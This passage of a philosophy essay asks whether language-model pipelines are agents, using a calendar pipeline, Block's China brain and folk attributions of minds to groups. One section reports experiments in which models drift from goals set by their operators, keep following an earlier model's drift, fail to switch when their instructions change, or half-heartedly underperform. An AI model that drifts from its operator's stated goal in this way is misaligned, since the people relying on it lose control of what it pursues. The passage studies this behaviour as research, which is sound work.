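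Even a model that passed every such test might have no goals. The thermostat's dial sets a target temperature for the room, but the arithmetic above doesn't identify any state of the model that sets a target for anything. A program that gives the model a task and lets it act has a more obvious candidate for a goal, because the task is written in the text the model receives.

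## A language-model pipeline with a memory and a task

A prompt pipeline is a program that sends text to a language model in a set order or in a loop, usually with stored notes and a stated task. Many pipelines also have tools, which let the model's output operate other software. A programmer can write a simple pipeline in an afternoon, and developers call many of them agents. If the three conditions count every such pipeline as an agent, they include far too many things. But two pipelines with similar parts can differ in whether they meet the conditions.

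### A calendar without double bookings

Suppose Ana has a calendar pipeline made up of a language model, a text file of notes, a task ("keep this calendar free of double bookings") and a tool that edits the calendar. Every ten minutes, a short program combines the task, the notes and the current calendar entries into one text and sends it to the model. If the output contains a command for the tool, the program carries it out, adds the updated entries to the text and calls the model again. The output can also include a line for the notes. The cycle ends when the model outputs "done".

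On Monday, a colleague books a budget meeting for Tuesday from 10:30 to 11:30, although Ana is at the dentist from 10:00 to 11:00. The next text the program sends the model contains both entries and a note that the budget group can't meet in the afternoon. The model outputs a command that moves the meeting to 11:00. In the updated entries, the meeting overlaps with a phone call at 11:45, so the model outputs a command that moves the call to 12:00. Now nothing overlaps, and the model outputs "done".

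The entries in the text carry information about the calendar and change when it changes. So do the values that the model calculates from them. These values must differ depending on whether two entries overlap, because otherwise the output couldn't depend on the overlap. The note about the budget group adds information that isn't in the calendar. All of these are plausible representational states.

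The task line is the obvious candidate for a motivational state. If Ana replaces it with "keep Tuesday mornings empty", the same entries lead to different edits, just as the same curl of a thermostat's strip has a different effect when someone turns the dial. But the line has this effect only because developers train language models to follow instructions. A model without that training might respond with more sentences about calendars instead of a command. The goal therefore consists of the line together with the model's tendency to act on it. The tool supplies the capacity to act, and the command it receives depends on both the entries and the task. On a plain reading, the pipeline meets all three conditions.

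A twenty-line script without a language model could also find overlaps and move the later event to the next free slot. It would meet the conditions about as well as a wall thermostat does, and one short rule would describe everything it did. The pipeline meets Jonathan Bennett's unity condition better than the script does. It can move a meeting, move a phone call instead, or shorten one of them, and the common feature of these edits is that they remove an overlap.

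### A chain that never checks

Another case is a pipeline that reports sales to an office in Lisbon. Every Friday, a program sends the week's figures to a language model for a summary, sends the summary back to the model for translation into Portuguese, and emails the result. The developer has included a file called "memory", to which the program adds each summary, and a line called "task", which reads "keep the Lisbon office informed about sales" and appears at the top of every text sent to the model.

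This chain never checks its results. If the office changes its email address, the chain keeps writing to the old one, and if the translation comes out in Spanish, the chain sends it anyway. A motivational state prompts corrective action when the world doesn't match what it specifies, but nothing in the chain detects whether the Lisbon office is informed.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a test that shows the difference. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without that state, and would also have acted with it in other similar circumstances. In his example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee explains why he raises his arm, because without it he would have kept his arm down. If the developer deletes the chain's task line, the chain still summarises, translates and sends, but if Ana deletes hers, the model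 has no instruction to remove overlaps and the budget meeting probably stays where it was.

The chain's "memory" fails in the same way. The program writes to the file, but no step reads it, so the developer could delete it without changing a single email. Suppose the developer now includes the earlier summaries in the text for each new one, so that the model can leave out old news. The file then carries information that affects what the chain does, and it would do so under any name. (There is one complication. A language model may receive the file's name as part of its text, and it might ignore notes from a file called "lunch menu". In that case the name matters because it is one of the causes at work in the system, not because it describes the file correctly.)

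Each call to the model arguably has a goal of its own, such as an accurate translation. A model that reasons before answering may catch and correct a mistake, and so perhaps meets the conditions for a few seconds. But this doesn't make the chain an agent with the goal of informing Lisbon, any more than a conscientious translator gives a goal to the fax machine that transmits her work.

The developer could bring the chain much closer to agency by adding a small step that checks for a reply from Lisbon and, if none arrives, prompts the model to choose what to try next. The chain might then use the task line to decide whether to look up a new address, telephone the office or send the figures to someone's manager.

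### Changing the words, the model, the notes and the tool

Tracing one successful cycle of the calendar pipeline proves little, just as watching Pettit's kitchen robot bin one milk carton proved little, because we also need to know what the system would do if things were different. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes several relevant kinds of robustness, including robustness to reworded instructions, changes in data format and faults in tools.

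If Ana rewrites the task as "make sure no two of my appointments overlap", the pipeline should behave as before. This tests whether its behaviour depends on what the instruction means or on particular words. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* says that users shouldn't have to discover "magic words". The pipeline could fail this test, since *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites 2024 results by Sclar and colleagues showing that superficial changes in a prompt's format can cause large swings in a model's performance. Passing would help to answer Dretske's complaint that what the thermostat's strip means does nothing to explain what the strip does. If the pipeline's behaviour changes when Ana changes the instruction's meaning, but not when she changes only its wording, then the meaning is relevant to what the pipeline does.

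Replacing the model tests whether the goal depends on one particular mechanism. Pettit wants variable realization within a single system, so the fairest test switches models in the middle of a run and leaves the task, notes and calendar unchanged. If the pipeline then failed to pursue the goal, that would be only weak evidence against its agency, since a cat with no spare capacity in its brain would still be an agent.

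To test whether the notes work as representations, Ana could add a false one, such as that the budget group can't meet on Wednesdays. If the pipeline then avoids Wednesdays for that group, its mistake is evidence that they do. If she deletes all the notes, the pipeline should lose the information in them but keep removing overlaps.

Changing the tool's format tests whether the pipeline tracks the calendar or only a familiar pattern of characters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of a flight database that switches from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025" and lists its fields in a different order. A robust system still finds the right departure time. Faults are more revealing than format changes. If the calendar fails to load, a better pipeline tries again, while a brittle one may treat the error message as an empty calendar, with no double bookings, and stop.

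Ana could even rewire the tool so that a command to move an event an hour later moves it an hour earlier. The model's parameters are fixed, but the updated entries would show the error, and the model could record it in the notes. Unlike a thermostat, a pipeline that did this would adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, which Kenton and colleagues require of an agent.

A pipeline passes if its task and its records of the world affect its actions in the right way across a reasonably wide range of changes like these. The calendar pipeline passes if it handles most of these changes. It would probably pass even without its notes, because the calendar keeps each cycle's results for the next. The Lisbon chain fails however well it translates. Running in a loop isn't enough either, since a program that asks a model for a poem about calendars every ten minutes would also fail.

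Agency in this sense is different from capability. Developers increasingly apply language-model agents to long and complex tasks in research, software engineering and scientific discovery, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026). Ana's pipeline can meet the criteria for agency without being able to do any of these tasks. The Lisbon chain may write better Portuguese than most people, but that doesn't make it an agent under the same criteria, which it still fails.

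### Beliefs and desires, theory by theory

Some philosophers think that systems like Ana's pipeline have real beliefs and desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with files of observations, plans and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing record of what it observes. The program prompts the language model to rate these memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and plan the resident's day. One resident's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

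On what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call narrow dispositionalism, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner has such dispositions. Interpretationists would also say that it wants a party, because little else unifies all those conversations. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that many versions of both theories also ascribe beliefs and desires to simpler systems that produce no language, so this part of the case won't reassure a critic who already thinks that functionalists count too many things as agents.

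Representationalism requires more, at least as formulated by Jerry Fodor, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat as its spokesman. He required states that can be true or false, that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. For example, people who want something and believe a certain action will get it tend to perform that action. The residents of Smallville store English sentences about what they have observed and what they want, and these sentences affect what they do. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the language agents' "language of thought is English".

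This is the most persuasive part of their case, but it needs care. They suggest that the best candidate for a desire is a sentence of the form "You desire that..." in the agent's memory. The Lisbon chain shows that such a sentence may have no effect. They are right to rely on how the surrounding program passes the stored sentences to the model and uses the results. Even then, a stored sentence may not be a belief. Suppose Ana's notes record that she is away on Thursday, but the calendar has her chairing a meeting that day, and the model's output always follows the calendar. The note is more like an old diary entry that its owner no longer trusts. A representationalist should count a stored sentence as a belief or desire only if the system is disposed to act on it.

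Other theories of belief and desire are less favourable to language agents. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief consists partly of dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view a system without experiences could be at most a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory, desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, which would exclude any system that can't feel pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do their duty without enjoying it, and that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Psychofunctionalists, who take the roles of belief and desire from an empirical theory of human cognition, might also exclude language agents because they work so differently from people, but that would bring back the charge of chauvinism. David Lewis's functionalism instead takes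 the roles from common-sense platitudes about the mind, and Smallville's designers built its residents to fit those platitudes.

Goldstein is more cautious in a later paper about language models and the chatbots built on them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence of internal representations but inconclusive evidence of stable dispositions to act. They test whether the models' internal states meet five conditions from different theories of representation: the states must carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

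One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal values whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. This is evidence that the model tracked the board. It could not have memorised all the possible games, because there are far too many.

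Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question about desires is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. List reports a similar objection, that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, and treats it as largely an empirical matter whether such systems have stable states that work as beliefs. Adding a task and a tool doesn't guarantee stability, but it makes stability easier to test, because we can put the same pipeline in many situations and see whether its actions still serve the task.

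### Stricter uses of the word "agent"

Computer scientists have their own reasons for wanting a stricter criterion. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that researchers and companies use the word so differently that they can't compare results. One recent paper used it for a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, while another used it for programs that learn to play hide-and-seek. As early as 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

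The definitions that Bent collects differ on whether the Lisbon chain is an agent. The company LangChain defines an AI agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, that is, which steps the program takes and in what order. This excludes the chain, because its developer fixed the order in advance. The news site VentureBeat describes agents as software that can reason and perform specific business tasks using generative AI. This description could easily include the chain.

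Bent proposes three minimum requirements for agency. An agent must make lasting, measurable changes to its environment. It must pursue its objectives by planning and acting in several steps, adapting to circumstances instead of just reacting. It must also keep and update a representation of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and systems with predefined answers do not meet these requirements. Systems that do meet them vary along five dimensions: how they interact with the environment, the complexity of their goals, their coherence over time, their capacity to learn, and their autonomy. An assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls is at the lowest level for learning and at the intermediate level for the other four dimensions.

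Ana's pipeline would probably pass too. A version without notes would be harder to classify, because it keeps no record of its own and the answer depends on whether the calendar counts as part of the system. The thermostat fails, since it makes no plans. But Bent applies the requirements less strictly than they sound. Goals are supposed to adapt to the environment instead of being "fixed optimization targets", yet Bent counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent even though its single objective is cleaning. Bent also avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical meaning and uses "agenticness" for the properties that matter to engineers, so the proposal is not meant to replace List and Pettit's conditions. Still, it identifies what is wrong with the Lisbon chain without requiring agents to have consciousness or a brain.

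Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, are more permissive. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and acting independently. Each comes in degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, provided we keep its limits in mind. They take the same view of a sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef.

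They also discuss the fact that the pipeline's goal comes from Ana, which might seem to disqualify it as an agent. People mostly set the end goals of current AI agents, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and the system works out the smaller goals and plans. Chai and Railton say that having goals set from outside is not part of the general idea of agency, since animals can form and change their own. But a system can still act on a goal that comes from outside. A clerk who removes double bookings because Ana asked him to is no less an agent, although he also has his own goals and could refuse.

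### Whether there is one thing that has the goal

Another objection is that a pipeline isn't unified enough to be an agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that we should credit something with plans and goals only if we can distinguish it from its surroundings and recognise it again later, and if it behaves reasonably consistently. They think language-model agents struggle to meet these requirements because of the models inside them. A model keeps no record of previous calls and has contact with the world only through text. It usually selects its words partly at random, so the same text can produce different outputs, and small changes of wording can have large effects.

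They don't think a file of notes solves the problem, because memory is "just another form of context". The program adds text to the model's input without changing the model. It would also be unclear how many agents there were if two pipelines shared a model but used different notes, or if one pipeline switched between several sets of notes.

The notes don't change the model, but the candidate for agency is the whole pipeline. The pipeline does change, because what it does on Tuesday depends on what it recorded on Monday. Sharing a model is not a serious problem either. Two companies can use the same accountant without becoming one company. If Ana and a colleague have separate pipelines that use the same model, each pipeline has its own task, notes and calendar, and Ana can change her pipeline's task without affecting her colleague's appointments.

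If Ana replaces the model on Wednesday, the notes on Thursday and the task on Friday, the three conditions don't determine whether she still has the same agent. They also don't determine whether a company is the same agent after it replaces its staff and moves from selling shoes to selling insurance. Perrier and Bennett anticipate this comparison and reply that stable legal practices make it the same company. This explains how we keep track of companies, but List treats legal personhood as separate from agency, so he can't say that a company needs legal recognition to be an agent. We can decide whether something is an agent now without a theory of what would make it the same agent later.

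The consistency requirement is a bigger problem for the pipeline. If trivial rewording regularly changed what the pipeline pursued, it would lack situational robustness. Perrier and Bennett say it is largely an empirical question how far the features of language models undermine these requirements, and several groups have run relevant experiments.

### Holding a goal under changed conditions

A system that fails at a task may lack the goal or may just lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. The experimenters also tested how well the model estimated a block's height when this was its only job, and calculated how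 high a tower it could build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Its score was

(actual height − height from random choices) / (achievable height − height from random choices).

If random choices gave 15 cm on average, and the model could have reached 18 cm but reached only 17 cm, it would score 2/3.

Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some of the tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated a remark that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. In another test, a tower collapsed partway through construction, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't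 matter worsened it.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The results also don't show that the models had no goals. People often pursue a goal half-heartedly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models competing goals, such as keeping their answers short.

Experiments on "goal drift" bear more directly on robustness. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the developer's text at the start of the model's input, set the fund's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The two goals required different shares. The model then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction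 to switch. A model that put 80% of its budget into the shares that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, would have a drift score of 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. Drift fell significantly when the prompt stressed that the stated goal was the model's "one and only goal", and the best model then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

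*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over thirty rounds of trading. The experimenters then gave these models the record of a run in which an older one, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted from maximising profits, and had them continue it for ten more rounds. The system prompt still contained the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money already in shares. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put insured patients first, most of the models recovered much better.

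A new fund manager who found that his predecessor had ignored the written instructions for months might also wonder whether they still applied. So inherited drift isn't obviously a failure of agency, but it shows that a pipeline's records can affect what it pursues as well as what it represents. If Ana's notes listed many double bookings that the pipeline had left alone, the model might start leaving new ones alone too.

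In another experiment, which resembles turning the dial on a thermostat, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profits for fifteen rounds, then rewrote the system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Claude that generates reasoning before it acts usually did. Models in this experiment almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly and hardly ever mixed the two, so the ones that failed to switch weren't behaving aimlessly. The best explanation is that those two models had a goal, but the record of earlier rounds did more to determine it than the line that stated the task. Even if a pipeline is an agent, then, its goal may not be the one its task line specifies.

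Much longer runs can go wrong in other ways. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The survey also links goal drift to compressing a long record to save space, which can silently erase parts of it. If a program shortened Ana's text this way and lost the task line, the effect would be like removing the dial from a thermostat.

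These experiments concern behaviour, and Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claims about what happens inside the models, which a realist like List will want to know. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

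When the experimenters removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The distraction is a minor failure of robustness, the same kind of lapse as when a person opens the fridge on the way to answer the door.

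They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values. The reconstructions were blurry, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. We would expect this if the model was acting on an inaccurate representation, much as the tabletop robot might mistake a bottle's position in bad lighting.

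But finding information inside a system doesn't prove that the system uses it. In a preliminary test, directly altering the internal values changed the model's moves only when the experimenters intervened in all of its layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They therefore leave open whether the representations they decoded cause the behaviour. Ana's pipeline is easier to test for this because its task and notes are ordinary text. She can rewrite either one during a run and see whether the pipeline's edits to her calendar change accordingly.

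## The China brain

The parts of Ana's pipeline are a language model, a text file and a short program. In Block's best-known example, from the same 1978 paper as the Coke machine, the parts are people, who have beliefs and goals of their own. Block used it to argue against functionalism about the mind, but it also tests the three conditions for agency, since they don't restrict what an agent's parts can be.

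### From little men to a billion citizens

Block first imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Nerves from its sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there work the nerves that lead to its muscles. Little men live in the hollow, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the system's current state. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. Each of the others has a similar task, and together they carry out a table like the Coke machine's, but large enough to describe you.

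Block then replaces the little men with the citizens of China, who numbered about a billion. The Chinese government gives each citizen a two-way radio that connects them to other citizens and to an artificial body. Satellites display the state letter where everyone in the country can see it. For an hour, the citizens and the body copy one person's functional organisation.

Block argues that a system could have your functional organisation even if it existed for only an instant, because its organisation at a given time depends on what it would do in any of its states if it received any of its inputs. On his view, an hour is therefore long enough for the China brain to have your organisation, even though that organisation includes how you would react to a week with nothing to read but the *Reader's Digest*.

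### Slowness, floods and boundaries

One objection is that the system would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. Block imagines creatures that seem almost lifeless to us until time-lapse films show them talking to one another. They can understand us only by watching slow-motion films of us. He sees no reason to deny that such creatures are intelligent. In any case, his argument requires only that a system of little men working at normal speed is possible in principle.

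Speed matters somewhat more for agency, because an agent has to act on its surroundings. A system that takes a day to detect a rolling bottle will not catch it. But Pettit requires robustness only across the situations a system is organised to handle, so a very slow system could still meet his criterion if its task were slow enough, such as tending an orchard.

Another objection is that a flood of the Yangtze would disrupt the system but not the person it copies. Block compares the flood to a bomb in a computer. The bomb can stop the computer from running its program, but that doesn't show that the computer never ran one. A critic might answer that the flood affects the system through the citizens' senses, and so counts as an input that the system handles wrongly. Block replies that whoever describes a system decides what counts as its inputs, and he counts only nerve signals in the artificial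 body. What a citizen sees from her window is not an input to this system, just as a piece of tape that a saboteur jams into a computer's workings is not an input to the computer.

Although we can draw the boundary wherever we like, whether it contains one person's functional organisation is a matter of fact. A boundary around the body and everyone on the radio network does, but one that leaves out half the citizens doesn't. So this case doesn't support Abel and colleagues' claim that the boundaries of agents are arbitrary, though it may seem to.

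### Block's conclusion

Block concludes that there is a "prima facie doubt" whether the system has any mental states at all, and especially whether it has conscious experiences. His argument about experience runs roughly as follows:

1. If this kind of functionalism is true, being in pain is the same thing as being in a certain state of the table.
2. The system can be in that state.
3. There is nothing it is like to be the system, so it is never in pain.
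4. Therefore being in pain is not the same thing as being in that state.

He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument, "qualia" being the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience. Since he claims only to doubt that the system has experiences, he takes the argument to cast doubt on functionalism, not to refute it.

Block admits that intuitions like this are unreliable. People once found it obvious that the earth doesn't move, and a lump of grey matter doesn't seem likely to produce experiences either. But we know that brains can produce experiences because we have both, and we have no such knowledge about crowds with radios. Block adds that people designed the system to imitate us, which explains why its body screams and winces even if it isn't in pain.

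The argument doesn't work if we replace "being in pain" with "wanting tea". The third step moves from the absence of experience to the absence of pain, which is reasonable because pain seems to be something one feels. But under the three conditions, a desire doesn't have to feel like anything. A critic therefore needs another reason to deny that the system wants tea.

### How many people the system needs

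Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that Block had greatly underestimated the number of people required. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate of at least 10^30,000,000 people. Nobody can imagine such a crowd, so our intuitions about it would be weak evidence.

Numbers of this size arise quickly if every possible input needs its own entry in the table. A hundred million light-sensitive cells, slightly fewer than there are in a human eye, can form 2^100,000,000 patterns, or about 10^30,000,000, if each cell is either on or off. This excludes the other senses and the different states the system might be in.

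Sayan replies that the Churchlands wrongly assume that every combination of input and state needs its own person. For example, a table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 10^20 entries, but ten people could add any such pair if each added one column and passed any carry to the next person.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson divide the work in a similar way. Each citizen has a telephone and does the job of one neuron, dialing certain numbers when certain others call. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each of China's 1.4 billion people would have to do the work of about sixty neurons. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson admit that the population is too small, that the process would be too slow, and that people would get bored and careless. But we can at least understand what the system would be like.

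The telephone version is also a better test of the three conditions. In the little men's version, one letter stands for the person's whole state of mind. Suppose the card reads G when List wants tea and believes it is in the kitchen, and K when he has the same belief but wants coffee. Nothing in the system has to correspond to the shared belief. As with Blockhead, this makes it doubtful that the system has separate beliefs and desires. The telephone version copies the brain's internal organisation, so if one pattern of neural activity carries List's belief and another carries his desire, a pattern of calls corresponds to each.

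### Whether the system is an agent

Suppose the citizens copy List while he wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen. The artificial body sets off for the kitchen. On the way, someone tells it that the tea is now in the office. The pattern of calls changes, and the body turns round. The system meets all three conditions because it has a state that carries information about where the tea is, another that specifies getting some, and a body that acts on both.

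During the hour, the system has as much situational robustness as List. If the office were locked, it would look for a key or ask a colleague. It has variable realization too, since if List's brain could carry the same belief in several patterns of activity, the system could carry it in several patterns of calls. Its behaviour comes from its own organisation, because the citizens are parts of the system, as Tex is part of Lin, and none of them steers the body from outside. Nobody wrote down in advance what the body would do on hearing about the office, because the instructions specify only which calls should follow which.

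The fact that the system is an imitation doesn't undermine this. Being an imitation explains why the system has List's organisation, but not why the body turned round in the corridor. The designers may have known nothing about the tea. To explain the turn, we have to mention what the system registered and what it was trying to get.

Most of the citizens have no idea what the body is doing, and some might disapprove if they knew. A critic might therefore object that they aren't acting together to get tea. But Pettit can't exclude the system for this reason, because in 2009 he allowed that a group could be an agent even if its members sustained it as unknowingly as neurons sustain a person. The goal of getting tea belongs to the citizens and the body together, and no citizen has to share it. It also isn't a goal of China as a state, which has its own aims.

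According to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, some people who use the example deny only that the system feels anything, and grant that it has beliefs and desires. After all, the robot body responds to its surroundings and changes them as we expect of something with a purpose. Others leave out the robot, so that the citizens run the program with no obvious connection to an environment. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think such a system lacks a mental life like ours. It also isn't an agent on the three conditions, because it has no way of acting.

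### Putnam's ban on minds made of minds

Hilary Putnam had anticipated this kind of problem in 1967. He didn't want his functionalist theory of pain to imply that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature, so he stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation required for pain.

Block considers several ways to understand this ban. If it applies only when all of a system's parts are sentient, it doesn't exclude the China brain, because the artificial body isn't sentient. If it applies when any part is sentient, it excludes pregnant women and people with sentient parasites. A better version excludes a system only if parts with that kind of organisation play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

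To show that even this version fails, Block imagines a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the intelligent inhabitants are much smaller than our electrons. They discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships the size of elementary particles and fly them in huge groups that behave exactly like carbon, oxygen and other elements. You settle there without knowing this and eat plants grown from these elements. Since your body constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, after a few years you consist mostly of tiny crewed spaceships. Your synapses work as they always did, and Block thinks you would be just as capable of thinking and feeling pain as before.

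So a mind can have minds among its parts, even if it depends on them. Block thinks what matters is how the parts contribute. The tiny pilots leave your psychology and neurology unchanged, whereas the little men replace both. He suggests we doubt that the little men form a mind partly because we reasonably assume that mental states depend on a psychology or neurology like ours. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's version weakens this explanation because its citizens copy a brain neuron by neuron. They process information the same way the brain does, but with telephones instead of cells.

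Putnam's ban would be worse as a condition on agency than as a condition on pain. If no agent could depend on parts that were agents, no company or court could be an agent, and List and Pettit would have to give up their main examples. Functionalists who want to exclude the China brain could instead require a particular mechanism, as in a proposal by Gualtiero Piccinini that the essay *China brain* describes. Piccinini ties the functional roles of mental states to the mechanisms that carry them out in the brain. Neither a nation passing messages nor a company automatically has such mechanisms, so a theorist of group agency can't use this proposal as a condition on agency either.

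### Fleas, replaced neurons and the size of the system

Block also asks what he should say if X-rays showed that his own head was full of trained fleas, each carrying out one entry in the table. He can't decide whether he would still know for certain that he had experiences. If not, he should doubt his own experiences too. If so, at least one such system has experiences, but someone who doubts that any such system has them also doubts that he is such a system himself. Block compares raising this as an objection to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God.

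This is a fair defence of his doubts about experience, because each of us knows experience mainly from our own case. Agency is different, since we can also recognise it from outside. If X-rays showed that half our neighbours had fleas in their heads instead of brains, we might wonder whether they felt anything, but we would still explain their trips to the shop by what they wanted to buy and where they thought they could get it.

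In a thought experiment Tom Cuda used in 1985, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time, each with a tiny man who receives and sends the same signals. After the first replacement she surely still feels pain, and after the last she is a system of the kind Block describes. If her experiences disappear along the way, either replacing a single neuron ends them or they fade slowly while she keeps insisting, apparently sincerely, that nothing has changed. Both possibilities are hard to believe.

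Small steps don't always preserve what we care about. Dennett's series of improved thermostats starts with something most people wouldn't call an agent and ends with something they might. But each improvement lets the thermostat do more, whereas each of the surgeons' replacements leaves the woman's capacities unchanged. If she was going to the kitchen for tea when the operation began, it is hard to see which replacement could make that description false. A critic can insist that agency requires living cells, but without an independent argument this is chauvinism.

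Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject the intuition that the China brain has no mental states, and offer an explanation of why people have it. The system is so much larger than we are that we can't see it as a single thing. An intelligent creature the size of a microbe would have the same trouble with a human brain. As it travelled through the brain, it would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals for no apparent reason, and might conclude that there could be no intelligence there. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that we make the same mistake about the China brain.

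The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the system has a mind. The same creature would see no overall pattern in a bucket of water, and there it would be right. We can tell the two cases apart by their organisation. The China brain has a state that corresponds to wanting tea, which we could change to make the body look for coffee instead, and the water has no such state.

### When an absurd result counts against a theory

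Block thinks we should reject a theory that leads to an absurd conclusion when we have no independent reason to believe the conclusion, can't explain the absurdity away, and have no good reason to believe the theory in the first place. He doesn't think a strange consequence is enough by itself. In his view, the functionalism he is criticising meets all three conditions. He knows of no independent reason to think that the little men form a mind and no way to explain away the absurdity, and he finds the arguments for that version of functionalism weak.

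A functionalist about agency has better answers. The China brain's goals and representations explain why the body turns round in the corridor, which is an independent reason to call the system an agent. The functionalist can also explain why this sounds absurd. We are used to agents of roughly our own size, and most of the agents we know can feel, so we easily confuse doubts about the system's feelings with doubts about its goals. Finally, List's argument from indispensability supports the theory without relying on this case.

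The same rule might still count against the three conditions in the case of the wall thermostat, where talk of goals explains very little. But anyone who applies the rule to the China brain must first show that ascribing goals to it is absurd. Philosophers' reactions are a small sample, and psychologists and philosophers have since asked other people what they think about the minds of groups.

### What people ascribe to groups

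In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published some of the first experiments on whether people ascribe mental states to groups. They gave people ten sentences about a company called Acme and asked how natural each one sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about what Acme believed, wanted, knew, intended or had decided averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences about experiences, such as joy and excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. In another study, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people ascribe thoughts to groups but not experiences, because of what groups are made of.

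However, the two sentences about regret differ in more than the word "feeling", because only the first mentions what Acme regrets. The same is true of the sentences about being upset, which scored 5.3 without "feeling" and 1.9 with it.

*How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by Sytsma and Machery, raises a more general objection. They repeated the study of ten sentences with 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh and found a similar divide. Sentences about thoughts averaged from 5.6 to 6.5, and sentences about experiences from 1.6 to 4.0. But the divide was just as clear when another 22 people rated sentences about behaviour. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" scored 6.7, while "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. People may find it odd to say that a company feels joy simply because a company can't smile or laugh,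 whatever it is made of.

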